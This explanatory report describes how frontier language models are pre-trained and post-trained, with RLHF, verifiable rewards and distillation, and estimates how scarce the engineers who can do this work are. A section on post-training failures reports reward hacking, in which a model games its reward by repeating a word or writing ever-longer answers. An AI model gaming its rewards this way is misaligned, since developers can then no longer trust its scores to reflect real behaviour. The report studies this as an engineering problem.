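# How scarce are the engineers who can train and align frontier AI models?

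## What a training pipeline is and who builds one

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the network, which means running it on data, measuring the error in its predictions, and shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run is one continuous job of this kind on a cluster of chips.

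A frontier company trains models at or near the best level available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. These companies need enormous amounts of compute, which is the processing power, mostly on specialised chips, used to train, test and run models. They also need people who have done this work before, and they compete hard for them. A policy analyst, a competition official or the founder of a new lab may have to judge how scarce those people are, which is hard to do without knowing what the work consists of.

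### From raw text to a released model

A training pipeline is the sequence of steps from raw data to a model that the public can use. Engineers call the choice of data, stages, order and settings the recipe. Frontier companies publish little about their pipelines, so the clearest view comes from developers who publish nearly everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, along with their data, code and training logs. The largest has about 375 billion parameters.

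A training pipeline starts with text, which a model reads as tokens (words or pieces of words). Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says models usually train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that labs gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much data as they finally use. Much of the work is discarding data. For example, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), staff at the Chinese company DeepSeek filter out web pages that software generated in bulk from templates. The Abu Dhabi team also made text, and about ten trillion of its pre-training tokens were synthetic.

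Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token. The 375-billion-parameter model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Because this stage takes most of the compute, the team had to make its main decisions beforehand, from small experiments. It fitted a rule for how large each parameter adjustment should be as models grow, and it chose the data mix by predicting how a full-size model trained on each candidate would score. Much of the skill in pre-training lies in this kind of extrapolation. The team then ran a mid-training stage on 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully, which increased the length of text the model can handle at once to 512,000 tokens.

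A pre-trained model is good at continuing text but not yet much of an assistant. Lambert gives the example of a pre-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1. When prompted with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it completes the sentence with George W. Bush and then goes straight on to the governor of Florida.

Post-training covers everything that developers do to the model after pretraining, and it draws on a small set of tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. Developers also collect preference data, which are judgements that one answer is better than another, and use them to train a separate reward model to score answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward model or another grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training applies the same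 tools to different data, such as examples of declining a dangerous request or comparisons that favour the harmless answer. The alignment pipeline consists of the data, stages and tests that make a model behave as its developer intends, and in practice it shares most of its tools with the rest of post-training.

Evaluation continues throughout this process. The K2-Horizon team used its test results to guide later data and training, and also checked the models for safety. Post-training its largest model took 13.3 days of running time, not counting the gaps when people prepared data and ran side experiments.

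### RLHF, as InstructGPT did it

The best-known form of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It suits tasks that are easy to judge but hard to specify. For example, most adults can tell which of two accounts of the moon landing would suit a six-year-old, though none could write a formula for making that choice.

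In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the training method that became standard for several years. They started with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that often failed to do what users asked. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing those who did well on a screening test, and built three datasets. The first had about 13,000 prompts for which the contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI used it for supervised fine-tuning. The second had about 33,000 prompts for which the contractors ranked answers produced by models. The third had about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and OpenAI used it for reinforcement learning.

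The rankings trained the reward model. For each prompt a labeller ranked between four and nine answers, and a ranking of $K$ answers yields $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The reward model then learned by minimising this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\text{mean}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the preferred answer, $b$ is the rejected one, and $r(x,a)$ and $r(x,b)$ are the scores the reward model gives them. The mean runs over all the pairs from one prompt, and then over the prompts. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability that a person would prefer $a$. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the pair adds only 0.13. If it trails by two, the pair adds 2.13.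 Reducing the loss therefore pushes the reward model to score answers in the order people rank them.

Even this short formula takes some skill to apply. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it learned the examples too closely to judge new ones well. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this. They also found training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, so they used one with 6 billion.

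In the last step the fine-tuned model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning maximised this objective:

$$J = \overline{r(x,y)} \;-\; \beta\;\overline{\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}} \;+\; \gamma\;\overline{\log \pi(z)}$$

A bar marks an average. The first two terms average over prompts $x$ and the model's own answers $y$, and the last averages over passages $z$ of pre-training text. The term with $r(x,y)$ rewards answers that score well. The next term penalises drift from the fine-tuned model that training started from, $\pi_0$. The model in training is $\pi$, and the logarithm grows as $\pi$ makes an answer more likely than $\pi_0$ did. The average of this logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because a reward model only approximates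 human judgement, so optimising too hard against it can produce answers that score very well but that nobody would want. The final term, with weight $\gamma$, mixes in some ordinary pre-training so that the model does not lose older abilities.

The labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but did no better on measures of bias. A separate group of labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that its appeal was not limited to the people whose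 taste it had learned. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the method aligns a model with the preferences of a particular group of people, in this case mostly some contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

### How the recipe changed

Developers have since scaled back or changed almost every part of that recipe, and *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the changes. In 2023, Meta trained Llama 2 with several rounds of RLHF and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained Llama 3 in six rounds and used the reward model only as a filter. Many open developers turned to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

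The bigger shift was to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name from the Tülu 3 project of late 2024. A program checks the model's answer by comparing the final number in a maths problem with the correct one, or by running a test suite on a piece of code. Because the check is exact, developers can use far more compute for training before the scores stop reflecting real performance. DeepSeek's R1 model made the method central to post-training in January 2025. Lambert identifies generalisation to other tasks as the method's weakness.

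In 2026 many developers began to split the job up. They train a set of specialists from one shared model, say for maths, coding and web search, and then fold them back into a single model. Lambert and Timbers give a technical reason, that maths, code and agent training in one run end up trading off against each other, and an organisational one, that separate teams can build specialists in parallel. The usual way to recombine them is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which the phone maker Xiaomi proposed in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). (Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often a stronger one.) The student writes its own answers, and training pulls its probabilities, token by token, towards those of the relevant specialist. In the notation of *DeepSeek-V4*:

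$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ its weight. This is the same divergence as before in a different job. InstructGPT used it to hold a model near its starting point; DeepSeek used it to draw one student towards more than ten teachers.

The method works well at scale. In *MOPD* (2026), a student with 309 billion parameters matched or beat its teachers on most benchmarks. But the method is also fragile. When the same researchers gave a smaller student a stronger maths teacher from outside its own lineage, training became unstable, and one variant collapsed around step 18.

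Not every developer has adopted it. Microsoft used other methods for MAI-Thinking-1, as did Zhipu for GLM-5, and the K2-Horizon team merged its five specialists by combining their parameters directly, which took a few minutes. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that simple merging keeps most of what specialists learned when they stay close to the model they came from. With six specialists that had drifted far from it, the best merging method kept 42% of the average gain, while the paper's own version of distillation kept 97%.

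RLHF is still used, as one component among several. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher" trained mainly by RLHF, on data that included newly collected preferences. DeepSeek has replaced the old kind of reward model by having the model itself grade answers against written rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations.

### The people who do it

InstructGPT had twenty authors, nine of them primary, and was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. Finbarr Timbers, until recently a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, says in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* that a small team could have managed something of that complexity. Newer recipes require more than a small team. Nathan Lambert recalls in the same conversation that post-training Olmo 3, the institute's 2025 model, strained the institute's ability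 to coordinate, which is partly why the recipe stayed simple. Larger companies have trouble combining work done in parallel. NVIDIA's staff built the teacher models and the student model at the same time, and found that teachers from very different pipelines merged badly.

Research scientists devise methods and decide which experiments are worth the compute. Research engineers turn those methods into code that runs at scale, launch the experiments and work out why results look wrong. At the frontier, one person often does both jobs. Job titles are a poor guide to who does what, and some companies call nearly everyone a "member of technical staff".

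Infrastructure engineers build the systems that keep the chips busy, and they need to understand more about how models learn than their title suggests. If a chip fails while a model is halfway through thousands of practice answers, for example, restarting the unfinished ones would bias the training, according to DeepSeek's engineers. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so restarting the others would teach the model to favour brevity. DeepSeek's system logs every token as it is generated and resumes from where it stopped. The same group runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, sealed-off computing environments in which models practise using tools.

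Data staff decide what data the model is trained on and write the software that filters or generates that data. Evaluation staff build the tests and catch abilities that get worse between versions. Both groups are company employees who help decide how the model is trained. Contract labellers, such as the forty who worked on InstructGPT, write and rank answers, following instructions that employees have drafted. Their work can be demanding, and some of it requires expertise, but companies obtain it through vendors, and the debate over scarce talent is about employees.

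The same training pipeline makes a model both capable and well behaved, so it matters for safety as much as for products. A reward model gives each response a single score, which has to reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI's Alignment team told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The resulting model was safer in some respects and a much better product. Someone who can make a model reliably refuse to help with a weapon can probably also make it stop refusing harmless questions, which makes that person commercially valuable too. Some safety research needs other skills, but training a large model to behave well needs these. Amanda Askell and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, had left OpenAI by the time it appeared, Askell for Anthropic and Christiano for the Alignment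 Research Center, a non-profit.

### Three meanings of "scarce"

When people call such talent scarce, they may mean that few people have the skill. How few depends on what counts as having it. Many programmers have fine-tuned a small model on a rented chip, but far fewer have run reinforcement learning on a model the size of DeepSeek's.

They may instead mean that the people with the skill work in few places, which could be true even if the skill is easy to learn. If only a handful of companies own clusters large enough to practise on, nearly everyone with practice got it at one of them, and a capable outsider who could learn the job in six months never gets the chance.

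Or they may mean that the number of such people limits what gets built, which is the claim most often assumed and the hardest to establish. A skill can be rare without limiting output. A hospital with four surgeons and one operating theatre gains little from hiring a fifth surgeon, and a lab whose engineers are waiting for chips is in much the same position. But a lab is short of people if its chips stand idle because nobody can work out why a run keeps failing.

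## Finding which skills are scarce

How scarce these engineers are depends on which skills a lab needs. A competent software engineer can learn some of them in a few weeks from public papers and code. Others require experience with long training runs on large clusters, which few employers can offer.

To judge whether a skill is scarce, it helps to know how much practitioners have published about it and how much it costs to practise. If practice is cheap, people can learn by trial and error even without a good guide, so the skill is unlikely to stay scarce. A good guide helps much less if every attempt costs a million dollars.

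Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing the work and that nobody has written down well enough for others to copy. Model training seems to involve a lot of it. Lewis Tunstall, who trains open models at Hugging Face, argues in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that matter never appear in the published paper. Hugging Face staff have tried to fill that gap with *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an unusually candid account of training SmolLM3, including what went wrong. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards, but training it on 11 trillion tokens still took 384 Nvidia H100 chips nearly a month.

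### Trials before a large run

A lab can rarely afford to train its largest model twice, so engineers test their decisions on cheaper runs first. Hugging Face's standard trial trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100s about a day and a half. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to roughly $600, which a university or a determined amateur could pay. But the team ran over 100 trials, and these and debugging together used 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

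Anyone can read how to run such a trial, but it's harder to know which results will hold at full size. The team's rule is that a change that hurts a small model will probably hurt a large one, but a change that helps needs more testing. For example, the team tried two newer optimisers, which are the rules for turning errors into parameter adjustments. Both reached a lower loss than the standard optimiser at 1 billion parameters. At 3 billion they diverged more often, meaning that the loss ran out of control, and the team went back to the standard one. A bug it discovered later may have caused the trouble, but the team never confirmed this, so it can't say whether the small trial's result would otherwise have held. Larger developers have to extrapolate much further. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, it ran some of its trials on a model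 with 3 billion.

Small models also do so badly on maths and coding tests that their scores are often no better than chance. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, get round this by measuring how likely the model thinks the correct answer is, whether or not it would have produced it:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 p(a \mid q)}{\text{bytes in } a}$$

Here $p(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $a$ after the question $q$. Suppose the answer is five bytes long. If the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,024, the measure is 2 bits per byte. If further training raises the probability to 1 in 32, the measure falls to 1 bit per byte. The model would still usually get the question wrong, but the engineers can see that it is improving.

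The Olmo team used this measure to choose its data mix. It trained many models with only 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and fitted an equation for each test that predicted the score from the mix. Then it searched for the mix with the best predicted average:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \le \frac{r\,n_i}{T}$$

The share of source $i$ is $w_i$, and the shares add up to one. The predicted bits per byte on test $k$ is $f_k(w)$. The constraint stops the search from relying too heavily on small sources. In it, $n_i$ is the number of tokens in source $i$, $T$ is the total number of tokens the model will train on, and $r$ is the number of repeats the team will accept, about four to seven. One collection of maths web pages had 34 billion tokens, so even with seven repeats it could make up only 4% of a mix of six trillion. For web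 text, the chosen mix improved the average score of 1-billion-parameter models by 0.056 bits per byte, although scores got worse on 13 of 54 tests.

Hugging Face is wary of both parts of this method. On earlier projects, its staff found that automatic ways of choosing a mix mostly just weighted datasets by their size. They now choose the mix by hand, and test data on the full-size model because a very small one may not have room for, say, several languages. Published advice did not always transfer either. One paper recommended making a quarter of the data code, but when the team tried this, the model's English scores fell, and the team settled on a tenth.

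A newcomer could follow either method from the published description, but knowing which advice to distrust for a particular model takes more experience. A bad data mix is also easy to miss, because the loss can fall smoothly while the model stays poor at code or keeps switching languages. A data researcher who tests each ability separately during the run is the most likely to notice.

### Faults in a long run

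Hardware failures get more common as clusters grow. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a machine with eight chips would run for over seven months between failures, while a cluster of 16,000 would lose a chip about every three hours. So working on a small machine gives engineers little practice at handling failures.

Keeping a training run going has become less manual. Meta's published logbook for its 2022 model OPT-175B records repeated machine crashes and restarts, with engineers on call to keep the run going. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 attributes most unexpected interruptions to hardware, but software handled nearly all of them without much human help. The SmolLM3 team kept a spare machine with the training data already on it and swapped it in whenever another one failed. An infrastructure engineer can spot a failed machine from ordinary monitoring, and someone who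 has run large clusters for another purpose would know most of what to do.

Faults that don't stop a training run are harder to find. Hugging Face describes four such faults from training SmolLM3, and finding them required quite different kinds of knowledge.

Within hours of the training run's launch, the number of tokens processed per second plunged. The drops coincided with slow disk reads, because the shared storage was full and kept moving training data elsewhere. The team copied the data onto each machine, but the drops continued and became sharper. The team then reproduced the drops on a single machine, which ruled out a hardware fault. They got worse when the team scheduled a longer run, because the program that fed data to the model was building an index that grew with the number of planned steps. A good systems engineer could have found both problems without knowing much about how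 models learn.

The third fault took more experience to recognize. After the team replaced that program, the loss curve looked noisier than before. The team remembered a bug from years earlier, in which badly shuffled data caused small spikes. The new program was reading long documents in order, so one poor-quality file of code could fill a whole batch. A newcomer might well have thought the curve was normal.

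The last fault appeared only after two days and about a trillion tokens. The loss was falling and test scores were rising, but the model was doing worse than a predecessor little more than half its size had done at the same stage. The engineers had split the new model across pairs of chips and accidentally given both chips in a pair the same random seed, so the two parts started with related values instead of independent ones. They found the bug within a day, because they had already tested almost everything else that had changed, and then restarted the run. They could recognise the problem only because they had saved versions of the older model for comparison. Some of the know-how was therefore in the lab's records, so an engineer who left for a new company could not take all of it.

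Anyone can see a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss, on a chart, but deciding how to respond takes skill. Some spikes pass without harm and others are the start of a collapse, so engineers can waste compute by waiting on a failing run or by intervening in a healthy one. When training OPT-175B, Meta's engineers sometimes went back to an earlier saved version and resumed with a lower learning rate. Researchers still don't fully understand what causes spikes. Small models with cautious settings rarely have them, so most people who can judge them learned on large, expensive runs.

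### What goes wrong in post-training

Post-training runs are shorter and cheaper, so more people can practise them. But the theory is weaker, and Ettinger and colleagues say they had to repeat experiments to find good settings, especially for reinforcement learning. Their final reinforcement-learning runs for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about five days, at least one of which was lost to instability.

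A common failure is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Nathan Lambert gives a simple example in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, a November 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. If the reward checks only that an answer contains a certain word and is at least 100 words long, the model may just print that word 100 times. The score would look excellent, so someone has to read the answers to catch the problem.

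Some cases are less obvious. SmolLM3 can answer briefly or reason at length, and Hugging Face later tried to improve the brief mode with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The scores went up, but so did the length of the answers, until the brief mode looked much like the long one. The team added a penalty based on length:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L - c \\ \dfrac{L - c - |y|}{c} & L - c < |y| \le L \\ -1 & |y| > L \end{cases}$$

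where $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $L$ is the limit and $c$ is the width of the zone in which the penalty builds up. With a limit of 3,000 and a zone of 500, an answer of 2,750 tokens loses half a point. Penalties set at around 2,500 to 3,000 tokens gave the best balance, and the model's score on a competition maths test nearly doubled compared with the version trained only on preferences. The formula came from a published paper and anyone can copy it. But when the team tried to train both modes together, each with its own penalty, training became unstable, and it had not found a solution.

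Another failure comes from using two programs to run the same model. Reinforcement learning needs huge numbers of practice answers, so developers generate them with software built for speed and calculate the parameter updates with different software. Both programs load the same parameters and should give every token the same probability. In practice they differ slightly, because computers round numbers and the two programs do their sums in different orders. For a token $a_t$ and the text before it, $s_t$, the mismatch is:

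$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{generate}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The average mismatch is small, but for a few tokens, one program can give nearly three times the probability that the other does. In one example, the generating software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software gave the highest probability to a colon and a new line.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of these differences. The researchers wrote generation software that matched their training software exactly and compared it with a popular program that didn't, using a 30-billion-parameter model and keeping everything else the same. With the mismatch, the training reward rose to 0.574 but began to fall after step 280, ending at 0.255. Without it, the reward kept rising and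 reached 0.753. In a separate test on a smaller model, about 17% of the tokens they checked had moved in the opposite direction from the intended one when the software was mismatched, compared with none when it matched.

Engineers can miss this problem if they rely on the usual warning signs. In another of their experiments, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, while KL divergence, which engineers use to track how much a model has changed, barely moved. Bad settings or a badly designed reward could equally make the reward fall. To suspect rounding errors, an engineer has to understand both the learning method and the numerical software beneath it, but engineers usually specialise in one or the other.

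Published fixes are now easy to find. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists several, including making the two programs match exactly and using a number format with finer rounding. A common fix multiplies each token's contribution by $e^{\delta_t}$, usually with a cap, to correct for the difference in probability. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this corrects only for the probability of the next token, not for the probability that the model would have written the preceding text. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch mainly as a problem of how the model is learning, and recommends smaller updates when answers suddenly get longer, which it identifies as an early warning. Both views could be right, since rounding errors might start the problem and large updates might make it worse. An engineer who understood this fault before the papers appeared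 had rare knowledge. Much of that knowledge is now public, but an engineer still has to think to check for the mismatch.

Small details can matter just as much. Lambert says a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 6 on a maths test under the rules that Meta used for Llama 3.1, and 74 under rules that accepted answers in more than one format. An engineer who trusted the first score could have spent weeks fixing maths skills that the model already had. Staff at Hugging Face found that their software had deleted every system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) from the training data. They discovered this by chatting with the model, having seen no sign of it in their test scores. Catching these errors takes patience and a habit of reading raw output more than advanced theory, and a careful beginner can do it.

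### Doing it first and doing it again

Lambert's *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published in Interconnects, gives an unusually detailed account of staffing for Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's post-training project. Tülu 3 was the post-training team's main job from mid-July 2024 until its release on 21 November. It had more than 20 authors and used between 100 and 600 chips at a time. The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints, or saved versions of models. Some were intermediate versions or competitors' models, but hundreds came from experimental training runs. At least 80% of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and finished in under a day.

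Yet Lambert estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the published method. The difference is mostly the effort of finding out what works. Two people, for instance, spent part of the project on rejection sampling, which trains a model on the best of its own answers. It didn't help, and the team dropped it. Others compared training algorithms or hunted for better data. Anyone who follows the recipe can skip this work and use the team's datasets and code. Lambert told The Cognitive Revolution that using the data unchanged on a different pre-trained model would probably give 80% to 95% of the achievable performance.

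Hugging Face similarly claims that two or three people with enough compute could probably pre-train a model like Llama 3 today. These estimates come from experts, and nobody has tested them with a team of newcomers. Experts tend to forget how much they know, and SmolLM3's problems show what a small team might run into. Still, the estimates make it hard to believe that reproducing a well-documented model takes a large group of rare specialists.

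Lambert estimates that pushing the frontier costs ten times as much as repeating well-documented work. So a company that wants a good model for its own customers has a different hiring problem from one that wants the best model in the world, even if they advertise the same job.

### Which work can more people share?

About 10 to 15 people were active on Tülu 3 at any time. One person made preference data, another trained on it, and others ran reinforcement learning on the result. Lambert more or less decided which data mix was final. He thinks a much larger group becomes a mess without managers, but that managers cause delays.

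Some parts of the work, however, are easy to divide among people. To improve Olmo 3 late in its base training, Ettinger and colleagues tested each new dataset separately. They took a partly trained model, continued training it on five billion tokens of the new data and five billion of web text, and compared the result with a model trained on web text alone. Different people could test data for maths, code and general knowledge at the same time. For maths, the team considered 25 sources, ran 80 of these short trials and kept five sources. Evaluation is also easy to divide, because one person can write a coding test while another writes a test of medical knowledge.

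The team then ran five main rounds of longer tests on combinations of the promising datasets, where the choices were no longer independent. The shares of a data mix must add up to one, so a larger share of maths means a smaller share of something else. A dataset that helped on its own may add little when combined with a similar one. Architecture choices also interact, and can change which optimiser settings work or how many chips the model needs. Even if five people each controlled one part, they would still have to agree on a single combination.

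Pre-training makes this worse because, as Lambert observes in Interconnects, a lab has only a few large pre-training runs a year, and every improvement has to fit into one of them. He thinks it is probably impossible to expand the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data, but very easy to expand teams that gather data or build evaluations. He also warns against adding people's work to a model just so that everyone has contributed. His evidence comes partly from private conversations at frontier companies, so outsiders can't check it, but it fits how the Olmo team worked.

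Training separate specialist models makes post-training easier to divide, but someone still has to make sure that the specialists will combine well.

The easily divided work is at least as valuable. Lambert estimates that moving from Tülu 2 to Tülu 3, mostly through better data and process, raised scores by about 14%, while an earlier change of training algorithm had added about 1%. He describes people at frontier companies whose whole job is to produce excellent data for, say, Python programming. A lab can hire more people for jobs like that and train them separately, but the few who decide what goes into the final run are much harder to replace.

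### Documentation and the cost of practice

Hugging Face's staff think that teams improve mainly by training models often, and that a team that trains a model every quarter will learn much faster than one that trains a model every year. The price of each attempt therefore matters. The table leaves out salaries and uses Ettinger and colleagues' assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Its ratings of public guidance are rough judgements. Published recipes can help newcomers with the upper rows, but the lower rows contain most of what an experienced person brings to a new employer.

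| Skill | Public guidance | Cost of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Running small-scale trials | Very good | About $600 for a model with 1 billion parameters |
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | Very good, including data and code | About $1,500 for a model with 8 billion parameters |
| Building evaluations and reading outputs | Good, though many pitfalls appear only in anecdotes | Mostly staff time |
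| Choosing a data mix | Good on methods, but experts disagree | Low with tiny models, thousands of dollars per trial at larger sizes |
| Designing rewards that resist hacking | Partial | Similar to fine-tuning for small models |
| Recovering from hardware failures | Good, and software now does much of it | Little chance to practise without hundreds of chips |
| Keeping reinforcement learning stable on larger models | Recent and still disputed | About $225,000 for the 21-day run that produced Olmo 3.1 Think |
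| Diagnosing hidden faults and loss spikes in long runs | Thin, with few candid accounts | About $550,000 for SmolLM3's main run |
| Making the final decisions on architecture and data | Very thin | About $2.75 million for one pass through Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter recipe, and far more at the frontier |

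## Counting the people who have them

Estimates of how many people have these skills range from a few dozen to several hundred thousand. They are based on employers' guesses, job advertisements, public information about companies' staff, and the lists of contributors in technical reports. Only the guesses are specifically about the people who can make the big decisions on a large training run, and they are the least reliable.

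### Guesses by people who hire

The best-known figure comes from Naveen Rao, then head of generative AI at the data company Databricks, who told the Wall Street Journal that there might be only a couple of hundred qualified people. The technology news site OODA Loop quotes the passage, which concerns candidates who have trained large language models from scratch or can help solve problems such as hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Robert-Nicoud's *The Fight for AI Talent* (2024) credits the Journal article to Katherine Bindley and dates it to 27 March 2024.

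The "or" matters because someone can be good at reducing hallucinations without having pre-trained a model. A week later, Sloan's (2024) Fortune article *‘Craziest talent war I’ve ever seen’* gave the same figure for the number of people in the world with experience in training language models and troubleshooting new AI platforms. The "and" describes a smaller group, because it requires both kinds of experience.

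In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (December 2024), Rao agreed with the interviewer that fewer than 1,000 researchers were capable of building a new frontier model. He thought the supply of people who can build and manage the infrastructure was growing, but that top researchers were still extremely rare. Eight people gave figures for Reuters' *OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent* (2025), putting the elite group at anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand. Mealha wrote in Euronews' *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (May 2026) that perhaps only a few hundred people could build frontier systems at scale, but gave no source.

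A Chinese headhunter called York gives a similar number for China alone, estimating that only 200 people there can lead large-scale pre-training. The estimate appears in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article about the country's hiring race republished from the news site 36Kr. In the same article, a ByteDance HR employee says the company's list of targets had a few hundred names when it began recruiting core researchers heavily in 2024. Another headhunter estimates that each large company has 10 to 20 people so prominent that the industry notices when they move.

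ByteDance's list is better evidence than the rest because somebody had to write down the names. The main problem with the other guesses is that nobody explains how they arrived at them, so nobody else can check who was counted. The people guessing also have reasons to think the number is small. Rao was competing for these researchers, and headhunters benefit when companies believe good candidates are hard to find.

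In The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, estimates how many people a lab needs to make progress. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described the talent war as a bet that a "medium-sized handful of people" will make the breakthroughs. Both numbers are widely quoted, but neither measures supply, and both could be right even if thousands of people were qualified.

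### Job advertisements

The most careful count of the wider workforce comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) set out to count people in the United States who build AI systems, excluding those who only use AI tools or whose jobs AI might change.

Each job advertisement was first assessed on two questions: whether the role directly contributes to the technical development of an AI system, and whether it requires technical AI knowledge, such as experience with the software libraries used to train models. A clear yes to the first question was enough to include the job, so a project manager on an AI team could count. If the first answer was "maybe", the job counted only with a clear yes to the second.

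Experts labelled 1,023 advertisements this way and found 230 AI development jobs. The researchers then wrote more than 60 rough rules for labelling a larger set. Some rules searched for phrases such as "build machine learning pipelines", and others used a language model to answer a question about the advertisement. Software combined the rules' results into labels for 50,000 advertisements, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on those. They ran it on a database of US advertisements and found 331,445 AI development jobs in 2025, about 0.8% of all postings that year.

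They tested the classifier on only 108 advertisements, of which 45 were for AI development jobs. It found 43 of the 45 and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 63, so 86% of the jobs it flagged were correct. With so few examples, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. (The results table in their brief appears to swap the sizes of the two groups, since the scores fit only the numbers in the text, which are used here.)

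Applying that result to the whole market raises a bigger problem. AI jobs made up over 40% of the test set but perhaps 1% of real advertisements, so even a tiny error rate on ordinary jobs could produce many false matches. The 2025 data must have contained roughly 41 million advertisements. The classifier wrongly flagged 11% of the ordinary jobs in the test, and at that rate it would have counted over four million AI jobs in the 2025 data. Its real error rate must be far lower, presumably because most advertisements are for nursing, driving and other jobs that it can easily reject. But an error rate of just 0.2% would produce about 80,000 false matches, a quarter of the total, and the test was too small to detect an error rate that low.

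To get from advertisements to people, Rathinam and Kinoshita took the share of AI development jobs among the advertisements for each occupation and multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation:

$$N = \sum_{o} \frac{A_o}{P_o}\,E_o$$

where $P_o$ is the number of advertisements for occupation $o$, $A_o$ is the number that are for AI development, and $E_o$ is the number of people who work in the occupation. For example, 52% of advertisements for data scientists were for AI development, so 100,000 data scientists would count as 52,000 AI developers. For machine learning engineers the share was 94%. Added up over all occupations, this gave about 519,000 people in March 2026, or 0.3% of US workers.

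The method assumes that the jobs companies advertise resemble the jobs their staff already do, which nobody has tested for AI. A bank might employ a hundred data scientists to write sales reports and advertise for five more to train models. All its advertisements would then be for AI development, though almost none of its staff do that work. If many employers are like this bank, the estimate of 519,000 is too high.

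CSET's older method counted everyone in a broad set of occupations, whatever their duties. Applied to the same data, it gives nearly 28 million people, 54 times as many as the new definition. Even the new definition covers much more than frontier training, since it includes people who deploy models or write software around them.

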